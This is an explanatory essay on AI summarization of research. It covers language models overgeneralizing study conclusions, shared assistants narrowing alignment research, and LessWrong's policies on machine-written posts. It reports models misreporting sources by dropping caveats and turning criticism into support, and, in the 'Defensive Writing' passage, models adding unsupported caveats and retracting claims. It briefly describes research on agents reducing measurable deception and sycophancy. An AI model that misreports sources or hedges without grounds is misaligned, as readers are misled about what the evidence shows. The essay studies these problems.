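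One of the trials in the sample compared a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide with a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that two specific doses improved control of blood sugar over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary read that dulaglutide was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

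Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. The newer models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

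Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20 percent to get the rate of overgeneralization. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the rate ranges from 26 to 73 percent, depending on the model and the request.

Claude did best, with no version differing significantly from the abstracts. Claude 2, the oldest, had generalized conclusions in 19 percent of its summaries. But Claude 3.7 had them in 40 percent, twice the rate in the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5's rate as significantly different from the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference for Claude 3.7 is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it sounds.

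Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion, though Claude 3.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they didn't test that explanation. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

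### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize research for other experts. The expert summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. This comparison didn't include Claude.

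Peters and Chin-Yee describe the result as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and an odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. If people overgeneralize in 10 percent of cases, their odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 0.54 for the models, and converting back gives

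0.54 / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

The models would therefore overgeneralize in about 35 percent of cases, not 48 percent. If people overgeneralized in half of all cases, the same odds ratio would mean that the models did so in 83 percent, only 1.7 times as often.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that 89 percent of LLaMA 3.3's summaries generalized, compared with 20 percent of the original abstracts, a ratio of about 4.5. They describe LLaMA's tendency to generalize as 39 times that of the abstracts, but 39 is an odds ratio from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the abstracts.

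The 4.85 odds ratio is also an average across models, whose individual ratios range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

### Is a broader claim always a mistake?

A summary should tell readers what a result means for them, so some broadening may be appropriate. Most people who read about a drug trial, for example, want to know whether the drug could help them, not just what happened to the participants. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general claims are essential to science and can make it easier to follow. They compared summaries with the original texts and did not judge whether any particular generalization was justified. They chose this standard because someone who asks only for a summary should get the conclusions the researchers drew, and the researchers may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence.

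This answer is convincing when a model adds advice or drops a dose, but less so when it only changes "lowered" to "lowers", which many readers would hardly notice. The percentages measure how often summaries went beyond their sources in one of these ways, and some of those changes were harmless.

The method can also miss real overgeneralization. If a text already has a generalized conclusion, the coding can't show that a summary has made it broader. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 had generalized conclusions, and the number rose to 91 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. For the medical abstracts, it rose from 20 to 50. Nearly all of the model's measured increase therefore came from medicine, where leading journals tend to report results in the past tense.

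Machine learning papers usually state their findings in the present tense, so they probably resemble the general science abstracts. The range of 26 to 73 percent comes only from medical abstracts, and there is no good reason to expect the same numbers for alignment papers.

### How people and models read generic claims

The harm from a generic claim depends on how people understand it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 people with two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

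The team showed each participant 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared as a generic claim ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, using a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

Psychologists read the generic claims more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers by 0.48. The chatbots' interpretations were broader than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were only 20 of them. If the same holds for alignment, a physicist new to the field may read its generic claims much as a layperson would.

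Participants also chose the wording they thought best for a moderate, statistically significant result. Among people who made a choice, 64 percent preferred "this study suggests" and 6 percent preferred the plain generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52 percent of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants and mostly chose "this study suggests".

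These ratings help explain why models write so many generic claims, but they don't prove that the models misjudge the evidence. DeepSeek often justified a high rating by citing related findings, and Peters and colleagues accept that a broad reading is sometimes correct. A model that can draw on fifty similar trials has better grounds for a general claim than someone who has read one sentence, but in alignment research there is often only one experiment.

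### Newer models and questions about AI

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 test on current models. The closest study, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), tested seven systems on research reports that draw on many sources. The questions come from four collections, including a computer science set and ResearcherBench, which covers topics such as how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

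Their program first extracts a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After the program has grouped the evidence by topic, a model scores the conclusion from 1, for a good match with the evidence, to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially overstated. These are the results for five of the systems on ResearcherBench:

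| System | Materially overstated (3 to 5) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Each system overstated at least 22 percent of its conclusions on every collection. Claude's advantage from 2025 did not reappear, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that Claude has become worse. A model has many more chances to drop a condition when it combines thirty sources into one conclusion than when it summarizes one abstract.

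The exact percentages are uncertain. A person who scored some of the same conclusions agreed with only 62 percent of the model's judgments that a conclusion was materially overstated. Two people scoring independently gave the same score 58 percent of the time, though their scores were almost always within one point.

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed three common patterns. Some reports turned a result from one setting into a general rule, and some used phrases such as "definitively proves". Others combined separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested. For example, one report took three techniques that can each make a model faster in some conditions and concluded that using all three would keep even a huge model fast.

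Overstatement was worse when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. To justify its choice, the agent tended to leave out evidence for the other approach. People often ask this kind of question about alignment, such as whether debate or interpretability is more promising.

### What one title loses without "well-characterized"

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents tried to fix problems such as sycophancy and deception. A summarizer could easily drop the caveat "well-characterized" from the title, which would make the claim much broader.

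"Well-characterized" here means people understand a failure well enough to measure it, usually with public benchmarks. According to the paper's discussion of future work, new or rare failures may have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve, and some of these failures could become dangerous in more capable models. Without the qualifier, the title seems to cover these failures too.

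Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would not detect this change. The full title is already a generic claim in the present tense, so both it and the shortened version would count as generalized.

Human authors also delay or omit qualifiers. The PDF version on Anthropic's website, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract mentions "well-characterized failures" only in the last sentence. The abstract also says the methods worked while "preserving general capability", whereas the version on the Alignment Science Blog says "largely preserving". A summarizer that reads only the PDF's title and first few sentences would miss both limits, even if it summarized that text accurately.

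Several other qualifiers matter in this paper, and most experimental papers on alignment have similar ones:

| Qualifier | In this paper | What readers may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and size | The main tests used models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters | The main results come from leading models |
| Artificial setting | Training took about 30 minutes per method, and benchmarks and simulated conversations supplied the scores | The fixes work in everyday use and survive further training |
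| Elicitation (how researchers bring out a behavior) | Deception meant stating a known falsehood under pressure | The model lies this often in ordinary conversations |
| Baseline | 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and improve their ideas | Agents are better alignment researchers than people |

The team also tried larger models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so a summary would overstate the caveat if it said the approach works only on small ones.

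The baseline is especially easy to lose. Anthropic reports in its short announcement that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The 85 percent is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20 percent is an average of all the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The announcement includes this comparison and notes that the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, but a one-line summary would probably keep only the 85 and 20 percent averages. Chen and colleagues add in the full report that the agents' score is biased upward, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results.

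A more careful summary might be: "Claude Opus 4.8 agents found training methods that reduced ten measurable alignment failures, mainly in small models. On the seven failures for which people also proposed methods, the agents' best ones scored higher, but the people could not refine theirs." That is about 40 words, compared with nine for "AI agents beat human researchers at fixing alignment failures." A tool that compresses every paper into one line has to drop something, but it should keep whatever would change a reader's decision. Someone deciding whether to fund automated alignment research needs to know that the failures were measurable, but probably not which GPU the team used.

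### Keeping the caveats

The simplest remedy in the 2025 study was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. But ordinary chat windows often don't offer this setting, and the result comes from older models.

Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers have their models report results in the past tense. That would bring summaries closer to the wording of medical papers, but the later study of generic claims suggests it may not help lay readers much. Psychologists read past-tense findings far more narrowly than generic ones, while laypeople changed their ratings much less, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.32 to about 0.81 points. A past-tense summary is safer if it names the model tested, as in "the method reduced deception in Gemma-2-2B" rather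 than "the method reduced deception."

Another option is to give the model more specific instructions than "don't make mistakes." *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) prompts a model to keep the authors' hedges, numbers and units, and to include any limitations they acknowledge. The prompt also forbids words such as "breakthrough" unless the authors use them.

Instructions work best when the model has the full text. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna had opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. The rest of the time they relied on search results, which often leave out the limitations. The team then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both:

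| What the model received | Luna: materially overstated | Sonnet 5: materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination cut overstatement by more than half. The reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long and usually kept the same main conclusion, with its conditions added. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, although people only partly agreed with the scoring model.

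Even a tool that reads the full text can't recover a caveat that the paper leaves out. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent rarer in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed about as common. This is consistent with authors' writing assistants removing hedges, but doesn't prove that they do. A tool that reads only abstracts may therefore find fewer caveats to keep.

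Wording is also a poor way to compare certainty across fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that claims are strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Within alignment, a confident sentence in a proof reflects a different level of certainty than a confident sentence in an argument about future systems.

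A tool could instead extract a source's scope into a form, then write the summary from the form. For an alignment experiment, the form would include the models and their sizes, the setting, how the researchers elicited the behavior, the baseline and the stated limitations. For a conceptual post, it would need to include the assumptions behind the argument and the author's stated confidence.

Singha Roy and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this approach. They gave models extracted evidence for and against each claim and asked them to revise their reports. The reports then scored higher on experts' grading criteria, by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 points for Sonnet 5. These gains were at least as large as when the models were given the full documents, which contained five to ten times as much text. However, the criteria measured general quality, not overstatement.

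*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested extraction on papers about microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 distorted nothing in 75 answers, but they omitted some information. Different models also tended to omit the same information, so having a second model check the form may not reveal what is missing. Marking a field "not found" would at least show the reader where to look.

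Asking for more caution can also lead models to add unsupported caveats. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 on added qualifications that had no support in the text they were given, and clearly more of them than the original paragraphs contained. GPT-6-astra added the most and retracted about 8 percent of the original claims. Claude added almost none in this test. None of the models added such qualifications when asked only to polish the writing, but both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did when asked for scientific accuracy.

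Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations. But of 60 qualifications added by three models, they agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Four other students found that GPT-6-astra's more defensive versions were harder to read and sounded less certain.

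The experiment tested revision, so nobody knows how often the same models add unsupported caveats to summaries. If they do, an instruction to "be careful about limitations" could make a solid result look doubtful, which also misreports the paper. A tool can guard against this by quoting the passage that supports each caveat, because an invented caveat has no such passage.

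## Do shared tools make researchers frame problems alike?

A summary that drops a caveat misleads one reader, but if most of a field relies on the same few assistants, many readers may miss the same caveat, open the same papers and start from the same description of a problem. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of topics, sources, framings or wording across a group. Variety can fall in one of these respects and not in the others. For example, two researchers may study the same topic from different sources, or defend opposite views in the same polished style.

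| What may narrow | How a shared tool could narrow it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics studied | Some questions become much easier to work on than others | Distances between the embeddings of papers |
| Sources read | Everyone sees the same ranking, or the tool favors well-known authors and papers | The share of citations that go to the most-cited works, or the overlap between reference lists |
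| Framings of a problem | Every summary uses the same default categories | Labels for how each text describes the problem |
| Wording | Different models write in similar ways | Word counts and sentence structure |

Nearly all the evidence comes from science in general or from creative writing.

### Better texts, less variety

A common measure of variety is average pairwise similarity. For *n* texts with embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is the cosine similarity averaged over every possible pair:

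average similarity = (sum of cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Three texts have 3 pairs, and fifty have 1,225. A higher average means less variety.

Suppose three researchers each write a short proposal for reducing sycophancy, first alone and then with the same assistant, and a grader marks each proposal out of 10:

| Researcher | Alone | Grade | With the assistant | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
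| Ana | Pay human raters to reward disagreement | 5 | Train on honest answers that raters picked | 7 |
| Ben | Weaken the part of the model that tracks the user's opinion | 6 | Train on honest answers, then look for changes inside the model | 7 |
| Chloe | Delete the user's opinion before the model sees it | 4 | Train on honest answers to questions without the opinion | 6 |

The three pairs might have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the first set, an average of 0.4, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.8. The average similarity would then have doubled even though every proposal improved.

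Whether this convergence is bad depends on how good the shared idea is. Say each of the three original proposals has an independent 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Now say each of the three new proposals has a 30 percent chance, but they all depend on the same idea and succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one works is then only 30 percent. The researchers would be better off converging only if the shared idea had more than about a 49 percent chance.

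Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this pattern in an experiment with 293 people who wrote eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to up to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher on novelty and 9.0 percent higher on usefulness (how publishable the story was) than stories by people working alone.

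The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with stories written without AI, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers had access to one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they had access to five. The scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

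Because the assignment was random, the experiment is good evidence that AI ideas caused both changes. The writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. If research works the same way, newcomers would gain the most from a shared assistant and also contribute the most to the loss of variety. But Doshi and Hauser studied short fiction, which doesn't have to be correct the way research does.

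### Would a different model help?

Using several assistants may not preserve a field's variety, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Responses from the same model had an average pairwise similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when describing iPhone cases.

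These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request should be. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, just because they answered the same question in a similar format.

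Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, so human writers might choose it about as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline.

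The missing human baseline matters even more for alignment. Ten competent answers to "What are the main objections to debate?" should have a lot in common, because the objections are in the literature. Similar answers would be a problem only if they left out the same objections.

### Which papers people read

A shared ranking can greatly narrow what a group of researchers reads, even if every post in it is good. Suppose 50 posts are relevant to a question, and ten researchers each read five. If they choose at random, they will read about 33 different posts between them. If they all read the top five results of the same search, they will read only five. Real researchers phrase their questions differently and follow up on what they find, so the gap would be smaller.

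Models also have their own citation preferences. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, isolated these in an experiment with 120 papers about training small models to imitate larger ones. They gave each of 11 models 120 writing tasks. For each task, the model saw 30 randomly selected papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

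The 12 most-cited papers received 23 to 30 percent of all citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6 percent if the models had chosen at random. The models also largely favored the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. Using several assistants would only partly reduce this concentration, since even the best mix of models kept about 55 percent of the average model's excess concentration.

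The researchers had the models repeat some of their choices with paraphrased abstracts, and the preferences hardly changed. The models tended to favor core methods and theory over applications. So hiding famous names wouldn't be enough to make a literature tool neutral, because the models choose mostly by what the abstract describes.

Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. The models look unusually uniform by comparison, but one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks. A careful reader would probably have some consistent favorites, so the experts may not be a good standard. The experiment also covers only one topic. The models' preferences had an effect only because the models could cite at most ten of the 30 papers. In trials without that limit, they cited 22 to 27, about as evenly as chance. Someone who asks an assistant for a long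 list will probably miss less than someone who asks for the five most important papers.

When models can name any paper, they tend to choose famous ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed about 64,000 citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill the gaps, apparently from memory. The papers the models proposed had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers could match only 40 to 82 percent of the models' references to real papers, and models recall famous papers best. The models also proposed more papers from outside the authors' own circles, whereas people often cite their collaborators and their collaborators' colleagues.

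*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Median citation counts for the real papers that ten models suggested ranged from 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. But human authors also favor well-known papers, so a comparison with their reference lists would be fairer. Invented references also shift credit toward prominent researchers, though they have less effect on what people read.

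Studies of how researchers use these tools suggest the opposite. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who came to arXiv from Bing opened books 26 percent more often, relative to people who came from Google. The papers they opened were also slightly newer and had fewer citations. Compared with other authors, those whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing also began to cite works that were 0.38 years newer and had 2.3 percent lower citation impact.

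This evidence is correlational, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause. Early adopters of AI may have been unusually curious readers. Still, the results are probably consistent with each other, because a model answering without search returns the papers that appeared most often in its training data, while a search can find obscure ones, and a person then chooses among them. If so, an alignment researcher who uses AI to search and then reads the results has less to worry about than one who asks a chatbot what to read.

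### How people frame a problem

A framing is a view of what kind of problem something is. Researchers could treat sycophancy as a fault in the training data, a result of asking users to rate answers, or a consequence of companies wanting people to enjoy their products. Each framing suggests different research. If an assistant always divides the subject into data, training and evaluation, commercial incentives have no obvious place in its summaries, and a newcomer could check every citation without noticing that they are missing.

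Messeri and Crockett (2024) make the best-known argument about this risk in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They describe a "monoculture of knowing", in which one approach to asking questions and deciding when an answer is good enough pushes out the others. They expect AI to favor quantitative and predictive approaches, because the tools handle these well. Scientists may then have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools.

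They also warn of a "monoculture of knowers", in which people treat a tool as objective, although it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data. They think more accurate models wouldn't solve these problems, because the problems come from how much scientists trust the tools.

Messeri and Crockett present an argument without measurements, but alignment has a version of the problem they describe. Current models help more with experiments than with conceptual work, and automated research has begun with failures that already have benchmarks. Researchers who choose problems where the tools help most will move toward questions that have a scoring method, even if the most important questions lack one.

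The closest thing to an experiment on framing involved statistical analysis rather than literature. Anthropic had 50 professional analysts carry out an analysis with Claude Code, and randomly chose which of two defensible options Claude would favor at each key decision. The analysts mostly went along with Claude, and few later named it as a reason for their choices. If readers adopt a summary's categories in the same way, asking them whether AI influenced their thinking won't reveal much.

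Liu and colleagues' test of missing citations suggests that a framing can also be lost when a model presents criticism as support. About 19 percent of the human-written sentences expressed disagreement with the cited work or contrasted it with the author's own, compared with 11 to 17 percent of the models' sentences. When the original sentence was critical, the model wrote a supportive one in 13 to 31 percent of cases. The opposite change happened in only 4 to 8 percent. The models were given only the neighboring sentences and a few details about the paper, which often didn't show that the author disagreed. An assistant with the full text might do better. But if alignment summaries have the same tendency, they could make a dispute about debate as an alignment method look like a series of papers that build on each other.

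Some direct evidence comes from AI agents doing alignment research. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, agents that had not been given different starting points "all quickly settled on similar ideas" and made much less progress. Even vaguely different starting points helped a lot. In the later work on well-characterized failures, Anthropic found that starting the agents from human researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. So variety among the agents may matter more than whether a person supplied the ideas, although the two experiments used different tasks. Neither experiment tested how people are affected by reading the same summaries.

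### Has science become narrower?

The most cited evidence on topics comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They computed an embedding for each paper and measured how much of the embedding space random batches covered. Batches of AI-assisted papers covered 4.63 percent less than batches of other papers.

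Scientists who used AI seemed to benefit individually, publishing about three times as many papers and receiving nearly five times as many citations. But papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that people were crowding around popular problems without engaging with each other.

The study is weak evidence about literature tools. It is correlational and leaves out computer science, where much alignment work appears. Most of the AI in it was older machine learning for analyzing data, not chatbots for finding papers. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happened mainly because AI works best on topics with plenty of data. Papers that use the same methods also share vocabulary, which could bring their embeddings closer together. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so they can't have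 narrowed natural science as a whole by anything close to 4.63 percent.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were more novel and more cited. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because each paper can be more novel while the papers as a group become more alike, as happened with Doshi and Hauser's stories.

The most relevant data on the period since ChatGPT show little change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, measuring the average distance between pairs of papers by the words or technical terms each used. That distance stayed almost flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell steadily throughout the period, probably because the field was gathering around deep learning, though the fall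 slowed slightly after 2021. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) had already found topics in AI research moving closer together between 2013 and 2020.

Much of the apparent sharp narrowing in biology and medicine after 2022 came from standard passages about licenses, data and authors' contributions, which journals had started to require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases of this kind, most of the narrowing disappeared. Anyone who measures narrowing in alignment research will have to watch for the same effect.

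### When only the wording changes

Wording has changed. Of the 14,484 common English words that Bekkerman and colleagues tracked, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell. In *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), Lin, Zhao and colleagues studied 21 million abstracts and found a shift in 2024 toward more complex words and simpler sentences. Those trends are correlational, but language models made the same kinds of changes when the team had them polish texts in a controlled test. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who wrote with AI converged in style, even when they used models from different companies.

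An assistant that steered alignment writers toward the usual term for an idea would make their posts easier to find. But the writers might also adopt the assumptions behind that term. Someone with a new worry about AI deception might call it "deceptive alignment" and leave out whatever made it different.

Wording also makes it harder to measure whether researchers' ideas are converging, because an embedding reflects a text's style as well as its content. If every alignment researcher had the same model polish their drafts, the average similarity of the field's posts would probably rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

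### Reasons to expect more variety

Alignment researchers may not have read widely before they had shared tools, which would weaken the worry that such tools will make their thinking more alike. In the 2022 analysis *Understanding AI alignment research*, most authors had written fewer than five texts, while six had written more than 60 each. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations accounted for up to 45 percent of its 988 texts, compared with 13 percent for the top five in tool alignment. Newcomers also followed the same short reading list on the Alignment Forum, and the karma system showed popular posts to everyone. A tool that sends a reader to an obscure arXiv paper would be an improvement on these reading habits.

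Search by meaning could also lead theorists to related research in other fields, such as the work on imprecise probability that infra-Bayesianism's creators had missed. But the tool would have to search outside the alignment collections, which are concentrated in the same way as the field.

People can also ask an agent to seek out neglected work by looking for posts with few votes, excluding the ten best-known authors, or finding the strongest critic of each position. Schaeffer and colleagues tested something similar with five alternative prompts for their metaphors, one of which told the model to avoid what most language models would say. All five made the responses more varied, as measured by the embeddings. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the responses that a model could classify.

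However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Different prompts may spread answers more evenly over ideas the model already produced, without adding many new ones. This matters less for a literature search, where the ideas come from the documents. The bigger obstacle is that most people won't try different prompts.

Convergence can also be a good sign. When researchers from different backgrounds end up working on the same problem, it may be because that problem is the bottleneck. An average similarity score doesn't show whether they converged for that reason or because they all followed the same summary.

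### How to measure it in alignment research

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI tools are making alignment research more uniform. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms appear together in AI safety papers, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who co-authors papers with whom. Both usefully describe the field, but neither tests the effect of any tool.

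Existing collections of posts and papers would be enough for a first attempt. Someone could take equal random samples of Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers from each year since 2018, remove standard phrases, and calculate the average pairwise similarity of their embeddings. To compare sources, they could extract the links and references and calculate what share goes to the most-cited tenth of works. To compare framings, two people who don't know the dates could read a few hundred posts on one subject, such as sycophancy, and label what each author treats as the cause. If the most common label covers 30 percent of posts in 2021 and 60 percent in 2026, framings have narrowed.

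Volunteers choose which LessWrong posts to include in the Alignment Research Dataset, so a change in their taste could look like a change in the field. Scry's index avoids this problem, but someone would first have to pick out the alignment posts.

Even a clear trend wouldn't show that AI tools caused it. Alignment researchers have focused more on language models since 2022, which would bring their topics closer together anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues compare the same authors before and after they start using AI, with other authors as a control. This method would address part of the problem, but it detects AI use from the text, so it would miss people who only use AI to search.

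An experiment would give a better answer. An introductory alignment course could randomly divide 90 students into three groups. One would use a single assistant, one would use several different assistants, and one would use ordinary search and the forums. Each student would write a page on how debate could fail and list ten sources. The organizers could compare the framings and calculate the overlap between source lists, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. Two lists of ten with four sources in common have an overlap of 4/16, or 25 percent. Experts would also have to grade the pages for accuracy, because mistakes alone can make a group's framings more varied.

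## What happens when machine-written text joins the literature?

The students in such an experiment would hand their pages to the organizers, but people on LessWrong publish theirs, and other people's AI assistants then read them. Tools that search forums and preprint servers increasingly find text that similar tools helped write.

Suppose an assistant summarizes a post arguing that debate favors honest AIs, but leaves out the author's assumption that the judge can follow the argument. Two users then turn the summary into posts. The next search for debate returns all three posts, two of them without the assumption, so the next answer will probably omit it too. The posts look like three independent sources, although two are based on a summary of the first.

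How far an error spreads depends on how often people repeat it. Let *m* be the average number of new texts that copy the error from each text containing it. If *m* is below 1, a single error ends up in

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

texts on average. That is five texts if *m* is 0.8, but fewer than two if better checking halves *m* to 0.4. If *m* is above 1, the error can keep spreading. The real value for alignment writing is unknown. Forums and preprint servers have introduced rules that could lower it, though mostly for other reasons.

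### LessWrong's two policies

In March 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any machine-written text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the post and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guideline, they had to spend at least a minute per 50 words, which is five times as long as it takes to read them at 250 words a minute.

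The essayist Gwern had proposed something similar in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, on the grounds that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Gwern wanted people to improve machine-written text until it was worth "reading and training on", a standard that covers future models as well as human readers. In a comment on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a moderator gave the more practical reason that submissions have to be reliably true without taking up much of the moderators' time, and that models made it easy to submit unchecked text.

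The moderators admitted a year later, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, that the rule about style had amounted to a ban. They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. Under the March 2026 policy, authors must put machine output in a labeled block that names the model. Machine output includes text a model wrote and a person revised, and text a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors don't have to label code, text a model only lightly edited, or their own sentences about facts and arguments a model helped them find.

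A detector checks the text outside the labeled blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high. This now applies to established users as well as new ones, and the moderators have lowered the threshold. A new user whose post consists mostly of these blocks will probably still be turned away.

### The argument from testimony

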